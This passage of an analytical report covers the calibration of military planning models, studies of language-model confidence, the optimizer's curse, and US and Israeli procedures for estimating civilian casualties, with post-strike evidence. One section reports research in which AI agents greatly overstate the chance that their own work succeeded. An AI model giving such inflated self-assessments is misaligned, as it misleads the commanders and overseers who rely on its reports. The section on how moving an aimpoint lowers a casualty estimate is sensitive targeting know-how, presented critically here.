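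Other accounts agree that the shell's hit rate fell but differ on the numbers. Daniel Patt, who co-wrote the CSBA report on mosaic warfare, told Congress in a written statement that it fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks, as quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). Defense One (2024) quotes Patt giving the same percentages but a period of a few months. The Kyiv Post cites a New York Times source who put the worst case at one hit in 19 rounds. The exact rate is uncertain because, according to the Ukrainian assessment itself, gunners fired far fewer shells late in the period, as the hit rate fell, and many of those shells went unobserved.

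Errors of this size ruin a plan. If each shell has a 50% chance of hitting and the shots are independent, four shells give a 94% chance of at least one hit. If the chance per shell has fallen to 10%, four shells give a 34% chance, and the gunners would need 27 to reach 94%.

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns ordinary bombs into GPS-guided ones, shows that such a decline can reverse and then return. According to the Ukrainian assessments, success rates dropped within weeks of the weapon's introduction in February 2023. The manufacturer delivered improved systems in May, but Russian countermeasures increased and the hit rate reached its low in July, although it was above 60% for much of the year. A model that gave every JDAM a 60% chance of hitting might look well calibrated over twelve months and still be badly overconfident for a commander relying on it in July.

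One weapon's success may also not carry over to a closely related one. Nearly 90% of the GBU-39 small-diameter bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, but Ukrainian officials called a ground-launched version of the same bomb ineffective. The Pentagon's acquisition chief, William LaPlante, said jamming and other tactical and logistical problems had caused the failure of an adapted weapon, which experts took to be this one. Clark and colleagues hoped that a model could predict results for "categorically similar" forces, but these two weapons had different results despite being very similar on paper.

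Ukrainian officials expected weapons that work now to become much less effective within a year. One senior official said the Russians "will learn how to fight" them. If they are right, any percentage given for a weapon's effectiveness also needs a date.

### Correcting the probabilities

Engineers can adjust an overconfident model without retraining it by using *temperature scaling*. A neural network computes raw scores and then converts them into probabilities. Before the conversion, engineers divide the scores by a single number, the temperature T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Engineers choose the T that best fits a set of examples the network did not see in training.

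With two possible outcomes, the raw score is the logarithm of the odds. Dividing it by a T of about 2.6 turns a stated 90% into 70% and a stated 99% into 85%, and leaves 50% unchanged. The correction keeps the plans in the same order, so it can't make a model separate good plans from bad ones any better.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that temperature scaling cut the ECE of one large network for sorting photographs into 100 categories from 16.53% to 1.26%. They also found that larger networks tended to be more accurate but worse calibrated. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) still calls temperature scaling arguably the most common approach to calibration.

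Temperature scaling offers no guarantee for any single forecast. If the engineers have enough examples and one number can describe the model's overconfidence, stated probabilities should roughly match observed frequencies on new cases of the same kind. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

Two years later, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They took networks trained on ordinary photographs and showed them photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on mildly distorted images, but its ECE rose significantly as the distortion increased.

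*Ensembles*, which average the forecasts of separately trained networks, held up better under heavy distortion. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Ensembles are therefore a sensible precaution against bad weather or a damaged camera. They are less promising against a new enemy tactic that appears in none of the training data, because all the networks would lack the same information. In another test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them a different set of images. Most methods gave highly confident answers, which were all necessarily wrong.

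*Conformal prediction* offers a mathematical guarantee. It puts a range around a prediction instead of correcting a probability. Suppose a model has predicted aircraft losses for 99 past operations that played no part in its training. A staff lists the 99 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 90th. If that error is four aircraft, and the model predicts six losses in the next operation, the staff reports a range of two to ten. Ranges built this way contain the true number at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is, though a bad model produces wide ranges.

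The proof assumes that the next operation is *exchangeable* with the past ones, meaning that any order of the 100 operations would have been equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. An enemy who learns from each attack breaks this assumption, because later operations are systematically harder and the newest is likely to have one of the largest errors.

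The guarantee also applies to the average over operations. If four-fifths of raids were easy, ranges that held for 98% of easy raids and 58% of hard ones would satisfy a 90% guarantee. With fewer than nine past operations, the method can guarantee 90% only by giving an infinite range or, for a forecast of success or failure, an answer that includes both.

Some newer versions of conformal prediction widen their predicted ranges after an outcome falls outside them and narrow them after a run of outcomes falls inside. They can adapt to a changing enemy, but only if reports of outcomes arrive quickly and are correct. The unobserved Excalibur shells suggest that such reports are hard to get under fire.

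### Confidence stated by language models

An operator can ask a planning tool that contains a large language model how likely a plan is to succeed, but the number it gives may not come from any calculation. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often they are right. It also cites earlier work in which models' assessments of their own answers became less reliable under distribution shift.

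*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on thousands of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age. When the guess had to fall within one year, they stated 34% confidence on average, but the actual chance, based on life tables, was less than 10%.

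The ConfidenceBench test covered 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the Brier score of a person who guesses at random among four answers and states 25% confidence. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. One volunteer is a weak baseline, but the result shows that a language model's stated confidence can be informative. Newer models were not always better, and one of the most recent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had the worst score, 0.367.

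A military plan needs many steps to work in sequence, unlike a trivia question. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison because it studies agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps with software tools. The agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and a second agent using the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

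| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These models date from late 2025 and have successors, so the figures may not apply to current systems. The programming tasks also involved no enemy, which weakens the case for trusting such estimates in war.

Instructing the reviewing agent to look for faults reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. For GPT, a recalibration method similar to temperature scaling worked much better, cutting the ECE from 42 points to 1. But the estimates had almost no resolution. Given a random successful solution and a random failed one, the GPT reviewer rated the successful one higher only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Recalibrating such estimates mostly moves them all toward the average success rate, so a commander who compared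 ten plans would learn only that each had roughly a one in three chance of success.

A second opinion from another company's model didn't help much either, because agreement among models is weak evidence when they are all biased in the same direction. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

A model's internal activity may indicate whether it will succeed better than the confidence it states. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the network's internal activity while an agent was working to predict whether it would eventually succeed. Their predictions beat those from methods that used only the text the model produced. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that models contain well-calibrated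 information about their accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Mammen and colleagues worked with small models whose internals anyone can inspect. A military that rents a commercial model may not have that access, and neither paper shows that the internal signal stays reliable when an enemy changes tactics.

An agent's rating is also easy to misread. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) distinguishes the chance that the current step is correct from the chance that the whole task will succeed, and argues for predicting the second. The same confusion could arise with the five-step kill chain, where a 90% chance of success at each step left only a 59% chance for the whole attack.

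### The optimizer's curse

Even a model whose errors average zero will tend to overestimate the chance of success of the plan a commander chooses. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Suppose every plan has a true 60% chance of success, and the estimates err at random with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Some estimates will be above 60% and some below, and the commander will see the plan with the highest estimate at the top of the list.

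| Plans compared | Average estimate for the best-looking plan | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | about 68% | 60% |
| 10 | about 75% | 60% |
| 100 | about 85% | 60% |

The table shows why the speed of planning software matters. In DASH 2, people produced three courses of action and the software produced ten. If all 13 plans were equally good and the same model rated them, the software's highest-rated plan would score about seven points above the highest-rated human plan, only because it came from a longer list. A commander who changes her task orders and runs the system again lengthens the list.

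Real plans differ in quality, which weakens the effect. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports a simulation with three options whose true values are equally spaced, replacing earlier published figures that were too low. When estimates err by 10 points and true chances are 10 points apart, the chosen plan falls short of its estimate by 5.4 points on average and is the best of the three 73% of the time. When true chances are 30 points apart, the shortfall is less than one point. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate is therefore still reasonable, but it is a mistake to expect it to succeed as often as estimated.

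The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are less certain than others. Suppose 100 plans each have a true 60% chance of success, and the estimates typically err by 5 points for the 50 familiar plans and by 15 for the 50 unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate will be about 71% among the familiar plans and more than 90% among the unfamiliar ones. Clark and colleagues want the software to find plans that no doctrine contains, but it would have the fewest past results to learn from for those plans.

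An error that is the same for every plan, such as one from underestimating the enemy, doesn't change how the plans rank, and the optimizer's curse doesn't make the error larger.

The usual remedy is to *shrink* each estimate toward the average for plans of its kind. If true chances vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the estimation errors have the same standard deviation, an estimate of 85% should come down halfway, to about 72%. If true chances vary by only 5 points and the errors still vary by 10, it should come down to 65%. Smith and Winkler used this approach. A statistical article published a year later did too, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of the article's authors. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a newer version reduced bias in tests at Meta.

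To apply the remedy, a staff needs a record of past estimates and results that shows how large the model's errors usually are and how much plans really differ. If 50 operations are barely enough to distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 80%, they will give only a rough idea of how far to shrink the estimates. The staff would do better to record how many plans the software compared before recommending one, since a rating of 85% means something different when it is the highest of three than when it is the highest of a hundred.

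## How harm to civilians is estimated before a strike

Clark and colleagues' command process has no step for estimating civilian harm, but the US military already had a standard procedure for it. In *collateral damage estimation* (CDE), trained analysts draw a boundary around a target and look for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. They change the weapon or the way crews will use it until the boundary contains neither. If they can't, they estimate how many civilians the strike will kill or injure.

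The description below mainly follows version B of the official instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the Pentagon has released. Defense Daily describes the next version, C, as classified. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites version E, dated July 2024. The syllabus gives no classification for that version, but the course requires a SECRET clearance. Some details have probably changed since 2015, though the school still teaches the same five levels of analysis. Canada, France, Australia, the Netherlands and NATO also run the course.

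### Checking the target

The procedure consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilians will the attack kill or injure? Is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

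Collateral damage estimation (CDE) analysts confirm that someone else has identified the target and that the *rules of engagement*, the orders on when and how forces may attack, allow the strike. If either condition isn't met, the process stops.

The analysts also consult the *no-strike list*, each regional command's list of places its forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. A place can lose this protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, such as storing weapons. Because the list may be incomplete, analysts also search images of the area. They have to count every building unless it is clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a house without a roof. The images should be no more than 90 days old, but a commander can accept images up to 180 days old if intelligence shows no sign of change. Even recent images can miss later changes, such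 as a family moving into an empty house.

### The hazard area

Analysts draw a boundary around the target to enclose the *collateral hazard area*. They take its radius from tables based on weapons tests, combat observations and computer models of blast and fragments. The radius accounts for how far the warhead's effects reach and how far from the target the weapon may land.

To estimate how far a bomb might land from its target, engineers combine two errors. Suppose 90% of bombs land within 8 meters of their aim point, and 90% of target coordinates are within 6 meters of the true position. The combined error is √(8² + 6²), or 10 meters, which means about one bomb in ten will land more than 10 meters from the target.

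For the first three levels of analysis, the radius is the distance at which a person has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The tables give this distance for a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. If nothing civilian lies within the radius, the analyst rates the strike "low".

A strike with a low rating can still hurt people. If ten people stand just outside the boundary and each has an independent 9% chance of a serious wound, there is a 61% chance that at least one is seriously wounded. The real risk is often smaller, because the tables round distances up and usually assume the least accurate guidance system. But on flat, open ground, a weapon's effects can reach significantly farther than the tables show. The Joint Chiefs also forbid using this method for live-fire training, because it accepts more risk than they would allow in an exercise.

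### The levels of analysis

The analysis begins with the largest hazard area and narrows it by restricting the weapon.

| Level | Weapon assumed | What a low rating allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional US weapon | Any of those weapons |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | That warhead, or in some cases one with a smaller radius |
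| 4 | A particular warhead, usually set to explode underground or inside the target | That warhead with that fuze setting |
| 5 | The weapon chosen earlier, with civilians still at risk | A strike within the casualty limit |

At level 4, the definition of acceptable risk changes to one based on damage to buildings, because earth or walls will absorb most of the fragments and analysts assume that nearby civilians are indoors. The instruction has two versions of the threshold, one limiting the extent of structural damage to less than 1% and the other limiting its probability to less than 1%. The Joint Chiefs also acknowledged that blast debris had proved a significant danger to civilians in operations, but that its effects had not been characterized.

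If analysts know that people gather outdoors near the target, such as in a stadium or park, they can't assume that walls will protect those people. If the gathering place lies within the level 3 hazard area, the strike needs a casualty estimate.

Analysts have other ways to reduce the danger. Most of a bomb's fragments fly forward, so analysts can recommend that the aircraft approach from a direction that sends the fragments away from a nearby house. They can move the aimpoint, or take into account a wall that would shield the house. They can also have an artillery shell explode in the air, which damages buildings less but is more dangerous for anyone outside.

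These restrictions may increase the other two kinds of risk. A bomb that explodes underground may not destroy the target, which is a risk to mission. The approach that is safest for civilians may take the aircraft past enemy air defenses, which is a risk to force. The Joint Chiefs describe CDE as a way to balance all three.

### The casualty estimate

At level 5, the analyst calculates a number for each building or outdoor area that the weapon could affect:

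casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For a building next to the target, it is 1 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the hazard radius and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half.

Suppose a four-story apartment building near the target is 100 feet long and 50 feet wide, for a total of 20,000 square feet of floor space. A quarter of it, or 5,000 square feet, lies inside the hazard area. The population table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six at night. (These densities are made up for the example.) With a factor of 1, the estimate is 10 casualties by day and 30 at night.

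If the analyst moves the aimpoint a few meters, so that the building lies only in the outer half of the hazard radius, the factor falls to 0.25. Even if a quarter of the building is still inside the area, the estimate drops to 3 by day and 8 at night, rounded up. The actual danger to the residents hasn't fallen by three-quarters over those few meters.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, produces the population tables. They list densities for types of building, such as schools, restaurants and single-family houses, during the day, at night and during special events. These are typical figures for a region rather than counts of the people in a particular building. If drones or informants provide better information, the analyst uses that instead. A Just Security article by writers who have served in military operations gives the example of surveillance showing more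 civilians than usual in a nearby building during the day.

Some buildings, such as a power station that supplies a base and a city, serve both the military and civilians. A strike on such a building always requires a casualty estimate, and analysts use a factor of 1 for civilians inside the building who are within range. They also count civilians whom the enemy has forced or tricked into acting as human shields. They leave out people who volunteer as shields, because the US military treats them as taking part in the fighting.

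The result differs from the expected civilian deaths in the coastal battery example. It combines deaths and injuries, so an estimate of 10 could mean ten deaths or ten broken arms, and it comes without a probability or a range. It also isn't really an average, because the tables use the maximum density for each type of activity, and a factor of 1 counts everyone in the affected area as a casualty. The number is therefore likely to be too high for the people it includes, but it omits others. The Joint Chiefs warn staff never to present it as a precise "casualty count".

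### What the estimate leaves out

The most serious omission from the casualty formula is the possibility of a mistaken target, since the formula assumes that the identification is correct. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. In the earlier example of a detector used in a city, only 27% of the vehicles it flagged were real targets. If a crew struck one of the others on an empty road, the collateral estimate could be zero even though everyone in the vehicle was a civilian.

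A commander could account for the risk of misidentification separately. If there is a 10% chance that a house with eight people in it is not an enemy post, a strike that would harm everyone inside carries an expected 0.8 civilian casualties from misidentification alone. To calculate this, she needs a probability that the identification is right, but collateral damage estimation (CDE) requires only a yes or no on whether it is.

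The method also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. The Joint Chiefs call the estimates "perishable" because someone may arrive after the analyst has finished. A crew watching the target can call off the attack if it notices a bus, but only while it still controls the weapon.

The method also excludes weapon malfunctions. It assumes that guidance systems work as designed, which is a poor assumption against an enemy who jams GPS. Once Russian jamming made most Excalibur shells miss in Ukraine, hazard areas based on the shell's normal accuracy would have been too small.

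Analysts leave secondary explosions out of the estimate of civilian harm because they can't predict them consistently. If a bomb sets off the ammunition in a weapons depot, the second blast may be much larger than the first. Estimates for depots are therefore more likely to be too low than estimates for other kinds of target.

Estimates include only some longer-term harm. When an attack might cause a flood or release a toxic cloud, specialists estimate the casualties and the analyst adds them to the total. But the formula has no term for patients who die because a hospital has lost electricity. If a strike is likely to damage a major power line and there are no other civilian concerns, analysts rate it "5 low".

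Some attacks don't require a formal estimate. The 2015 instruction exempts tank guns, as well as most guns and small rockets fired from aircraft, on the grounds that the danger comes from where the rounds land rather than from large explosions. When time is short, a pilot or a soldier directing aircraft from the ground can make a quick verbal assessment called field CDE. The Joint Chiefs describe it as a "degraded mode" that creates more risk.

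The writers in Just Security caution that US procedures for protecting civilians developed mainly in wars against insurgents, and that many would not work against an opponent of similar strength. Such a war would be larger and faster, and the enemy could disrupt the information that the estimates need. Clark and colleagues designed mosaic warfare for these same conditions.

### Casualty thresholds

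The casualty estimate also determines who may approve the strike. Under the 2015 instruction, the rules of engagement set a *noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value*. A strike is "5 low" if the estimate is at or below the cutoff and "5 high" if it is above. The secretary of defense or the president decides on "5 high" strikes unless they have delegated that decision.

With a cutoff of 12, the analyst would write "day attack only" for the apartment building, because its estimates are 10 by day and 30 at night. The small change of aimpoint would lower the nighttime estimate to 8, which is also below the cutoff, so no higher authority would have to approve the strike. Small errors or choices in the analysis can therefore change who accepts the risk.

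Lower limits on expected civilian deaths can send a decision only slightly higher up the chain of command. In an example from Just Security, a strike expected to kill two civilians might require approval from a one-star general instead of the lower-ranking team that normally handles targets. Some limits are close to zero, as in 2013, when the Obama administration required "near certainty" that counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities would not kill or injure any civilians.

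The Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Defense Daily that without such a number, nothing forces a conversation about how many civilian casualties are acceptable. But according to the Just Security article, the rules of engagement still tie the authority to approve a strike to tolerance levels for civilian casualties. The change may therefore have affected the terminology more than the practice, though this is hard to confirm because the rules for particular operations are often secret.

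The law requires the commander to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, so a casualty cutoff doesn't determine whether a strike is lawful. The cutoff also applies to each strike separately. With a cutoff of 12, a hundred strikes estimated at 10 casualties each would all fall below it, but together they would add up to 1,000 expected casualties.

### Israel's automated estimates in Gaza

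The Israeli military reportedly used software to estimate how many civilians were in a home in Gaza. The software multiplied the number of residents before the war by the estimated share who had stayed in the area, according to an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets. The investigation was mainly about Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants, and was based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers.

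If a building had 40 registered residents and the military assumed that 10% had stayed, the software would estimate that four people were at risk. If half had actually stayed, 20 people would be at risk, five times the estimate, because the assumed percentage was wrong even though the arithmetic was correct.

This difference could decide whether a strike went ahead. Fortune (2024), relaying the investigation, reports that the military accepted as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. An estimate of four would be well within that limit, and an estimate of 20 would be at or above it. For a Hamas commander, the military authorized the killing of as many as 100 civilians, according to a summary of the same investigation on Nordot.

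Even an accurate estimate of the share of residents who stayed in a neighborhood can be wrong for every building in it. Suppose ten buildings each had 40 residents, and 10% of the 400 people stayed. If all 40 of them took shelter in one building, the software would estimate four people in each. That would be four too many for each of the nine empty buildings and 36 too few for the occupied one. A count based on registered residents would also miss people who had fled there from elsewhere.

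Human Rights Watch (2024) describes an Israeli tool that tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of parts of northern Gaza. Phones are an imperfect measure of people because small children don't carry them, and a dead battery or a broken network can look like a departure. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the military often relied on a crude statistical model based mainly on phone use across a wider neighborhood, rather than on close surveillance of the target building.

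The Israeli military disputes much of this account. In reply to the April reports, it denied using an AI system to identify militants and described its software as a tool that helps analysts. It also said its procedures require an assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral harm for each target. It told the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, but that its forces had consistently followed the law.

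These replies don't show whether the estimates were accurate. An officer can assess each strike individually and still rely on a neighborhood average for the number of people inside. Fortune reports that, according to +972's sources, some systems often misjudged how many other people were in the building. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* accuses the military of using "incomplete data, flawed calculations, and tools not fit for purpose". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defense institute, concludes that the military's use of AI has had more to do with speed than accuracy. Outsiders can't measure the errors without the military's estimates and a reliable count of the people in each building.

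The reported Israeli method and the American one have the same weakness. When analysts have no current information about a building, both methods use a figure for a larger group. The US tables give typical densities for similar buildings in the region during ordinary life, so they may be badly wrong once people start to flee. The Israeli method started from the area's former residents and tried to correct for flight, so its accuracy depended on how well the military could measure how many people had left.

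### Software in US estimates

US analysts have used software to estimate collateral damage for many years. An earlier version of the instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), names two authorized programs. By 2015, analysts could follow the procedure with or without an automated tool. Programs can draw the hazard area, measure distances and do the arithmetic for the casualty estimate, and an analyst can check all of this by hand.

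The Joint Targeting School's 2026 course still emphasizes the manual method of collateral damage estimation (CDE). Students spend five days on it and must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam. They use a program called DCIDE, though students who use calculators get 105 minutes for the practical exam instead of 90. After the exams, students get a one-hour introduction to automated CDE, which isn't tested. The syllabus cites the schools' different software limitations and does not mention machine learning.

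The syllabus covers basic training, so it doesn't rule out the use of AI in actual operations. Public descriptions of Maven don't show whether AI helped produce collateral estimates for the 13,000 targets in Iran, or how many of those targets received a full estimate.

The speed of target selection creates pressure to automate estimates of civilian harm. If a full estimate takes one analyst half an hour, the average of 340 targets a day in Iran would require 170 hours of work, or about 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. At the same rate, if Maven produced 1,000 recommendations an hour and each needed an estimate, 500 analysts would have to work at once.

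Machine learning could help with tasks such as finding buildings missing from the no-strike list or counting people in drone video. It could also introduce the errors described in the previous section. A detector that misses 10% of people in the open would miss a larger share under trees or smoke, and the casualty estimate would fall without any sign that something was wrong.

Planning software could add a version of the optimizer's curse. If it tries hundreds of combinations of weapon, aimpoint and time to find one below the casualty threshold, it will tend to select combinations whose estimates are too low. The sudden drop in the casualty factor from 1 to 0.25 would make this worse, because the software could lower the estimate by moving an aimpoint a few meters while barely reducing the danger to people in the building.

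## How collateral estimates compare with what was found after strikes

Testing collateral damage estimation (CDE) would require comparing the casualty estimates for a random sample of strikes with the number of civilians those strikes killed or injured. No such comparison seems to be public. Journalists, human rights groups and the US military have studied the results of many strikes, but mostly without the estimates. Their work shows that the military missed many civilian deaths. In some of the worst strikes, the military had misidentified the target, so nobody could have estimated the collateral harm correctly.

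### The missing comparison

These imaginary results for 1,000 strikes show what a test could reveal:

| Estimate before the strike | Strikes | Casualties predicted | Casualties found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 450 |
| 1 to 10 | 80 | 400 | 200 |
| More than 10 | 20 | 300 | 150 |

The estimates total 700 casualties and 800 were found, but the totals are close only because two large errors nearly cancel out. In the 100 strikes where analysts expected casualties, the estimates were twice too high. Where analysts expected none, 450 casualties were found. A staff that reviewed only the first group would conclude that its method was too cautious. If it reviewed only strikes that drew complaints, it would probably conclude that its method was not cautious enough. The sample therefore has to include strikes that nobody complained about.

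The staff would also have to keep the assumptions behind each estimate. If analysts predict two casualties and investigators find 20, the difference alone doesn't show whether the analysts misjudged how many people were in the building or how far the blast would reach.

A 2010 study by Joint Staff researchers called for checking collateral estimates against what was found after strikes, according to Defense Daily. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, worked on that study and co-wrote a second one in 2018, which reported that the estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". Lewis argued that a comparison could help commanders as well as civilians, because correcting estimates that are too high would allow attacks that the military now avoids needlessly.

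US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily that CDE is a process that trained analysts follow, not an algorithm or a computer program. The analysts' estimates still need testing, and anyone with the records could score them just as they would score a program's. Lewis said nobody had done the work because no office was responsible for it and it had no dedicated funding.

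### RAND's review of the Pentagon's records

*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) reports an independent study, ordered by Congress, of how the Pentagon handles civilian casualties. The researchers, who came from RAND and CNA and included Lewis, interviewed more than 80 people, among them officials, military planners and staff of nongovernmental organizations. They also analyzed casualty assessments, investigations and strike data.

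McNerney and colleagues found weaknesses in the records needed to test collateral damage estimates. Air forces inherently struggle to detect civilian harm, especially when they strike buildings. The military's data can be incomplete, and units can't always reconstruct what happened in an operation. McNerney and colleagues also cite a Joint Staff review, which found that outside reports were the source for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. If analysts had compared their estimates only with the military's own reports, they would have missed more than half of the casualties that the Pentagon accepted.

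The standard of proof can also distort the comparison. Suppose the military receives 100 reports of five deaths each, and each report has a 40% chance of being true. If the military counts only reports that are more likely true than false, its total is zero, although the expected number of deaths is 200. If each report has a 60% chance of being true, the military counts all 500 deaths, although the expected number is 300. RAND found that the military demanded stronger evidence than its stated standard required, and recommended using a range of casualty estimates.

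RAND recommends that the Pentagon improve its system for storing data on civilian harm and include that harm in intelligence estimates before an operation and in assessments afterwards. These changes would supply much of the data needed to test CDE predictions, but RAND's recommendations on assessments don't include comparing those predictions with outcomes strike by strike or recalibrating the method.

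The review also found that the military usually treated each investigation as a separate event and that the people involved in a strike often never saw the findings, so an analyst whose estimate was wrong might never learn of the error or use it to improve later estimates.

### Occupancy and blast errors in Mosul

On March 17, 2017, two Islamic State snipers were firing from the second floor of a building in west Mosul, within 65 meters of Iraqi troops. A US aircraft dropped a 558-pound guided bomb with a delayed fuze. The bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died.

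Two errors contributed to this result. The first was that Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, didn't know that more than 100 civilians were in the building. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and reports from before the strike give conflicting accounts of how likely civilian casualties were. The second error concerned the blast, which was much larger than the bomb alone would have caused.

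According to military documents cited by Defense Daily, the staff skipped even an informal collateral estimate because the threat to the Iraqi troops was immediate and earlier observation suggested that few civilians were there. A formal estimate based on the same observation would probably still have been far too low, and collateral damage estimation leaves out secondary explosions. The strike therefore shows how an estimate could have failed, although it doesn't test a completed one.

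Brigadier General Matthew Isler, the investigating officer, concluded that Richardson would not have approved the strike if he had known how many civilians were inside. John Emery, a scholar who has written on algorithmic targeting, called the strike negligent. He argued that the military had assumed away a high probability of civilian casualties despite its own earlier assessment and what it knew of urban warfare.

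Lewis saw the same problem in other strikes on buildings, which caused casualties that nobody had anticipated during approval. If investigators kept finding more people in buildings than analysts had predicted, the staff could reduce this kind of error by raising the population densities in its tables for similar conditions.

### Surveys in Iraq and Syria

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted*, a 2017 investigation in the New York Times Magazine. They tried to find every strike in three areas, and their sample there included 103 strikes by the US-led coalition. About one in five of these had killed civilians, compared with about one in 157 in the coalition's own figures for Iraq.

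With 103 strikes, a rate of 20% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Even a true rate of 12%, two standard errors lower, would be about 19 times the coalition's figure, so chance can't explain the gap. The choice of areas might explain some of it, because Khan and Gopal surveyed places that Islamic State had held and the coalition had bombed, while the coalition's figure covers the whole country.

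Their survey doesn't measure the accuracy of CDE, because they didn't have an estimate for each strike. But in about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they could find no Islamic State target nearby. A better model of blast or occupancy would not have prevented those deaths if the military had chosen the wrong building. In one case, the coalition bombed two family homes in Mosul that it had mistaken for a car-bomb facility, killing four of Basim Razzo's relatives.

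Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued in Foreign Policy in September 2017 that reports of civilian casualties were vastly inflated. Khan and Gopal visited the strike sites, so their findings are stronger evidence than a general claim about precision, though witnesses can be wrong about who was a fighter.

In 2021 the New York Times published Khan's analysis of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents but accounted for nearly a third of the dead and injured. Captain Bill Urban, a Central Command spokesman, replied that mistakes happen even with the best technology and that the military tries to learn from them.

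The 17% figure seems to conflict with the Joint Chiefs' statement that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. But the two claims cover different sets of incidents, and investigators may classify the same error differently. If a crew fails to notice a family in a house that fighters are using, one investigator might call it misidentification and another an error in estimating occupancy.

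The gap in Raqqa, Syria, was also large. Amnesty International and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reported in 2019 that the coalition had killed more than 1,600 civilians there between June and October 2017. By then, the coalition had accepted responsibility for 159 deaths, about a tenth as many. Researchers visited more than 200 strike locations and interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors. RAND's 2022 study of the battle used 1,600 as the top of its range for civilian deaths.

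A total for a city can't show which estimates were wrong. Amnesty and Airwars' count of 1,600 deaths also includes people killed by artillery, which may have had different rules and estimates from the airstrikes. But the choice of casualty records matters, because an estimate that looked accurate against the coalition's count of 159 deaths could be low by a factor of ten against the 1,600.

### Somalia before and after Maven

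The Pentagon introduced Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compares civilian harm from US strikes before and after that date. It reports that harm rose and that there is no evidence that Maven reduced it or made targeting more accurate.

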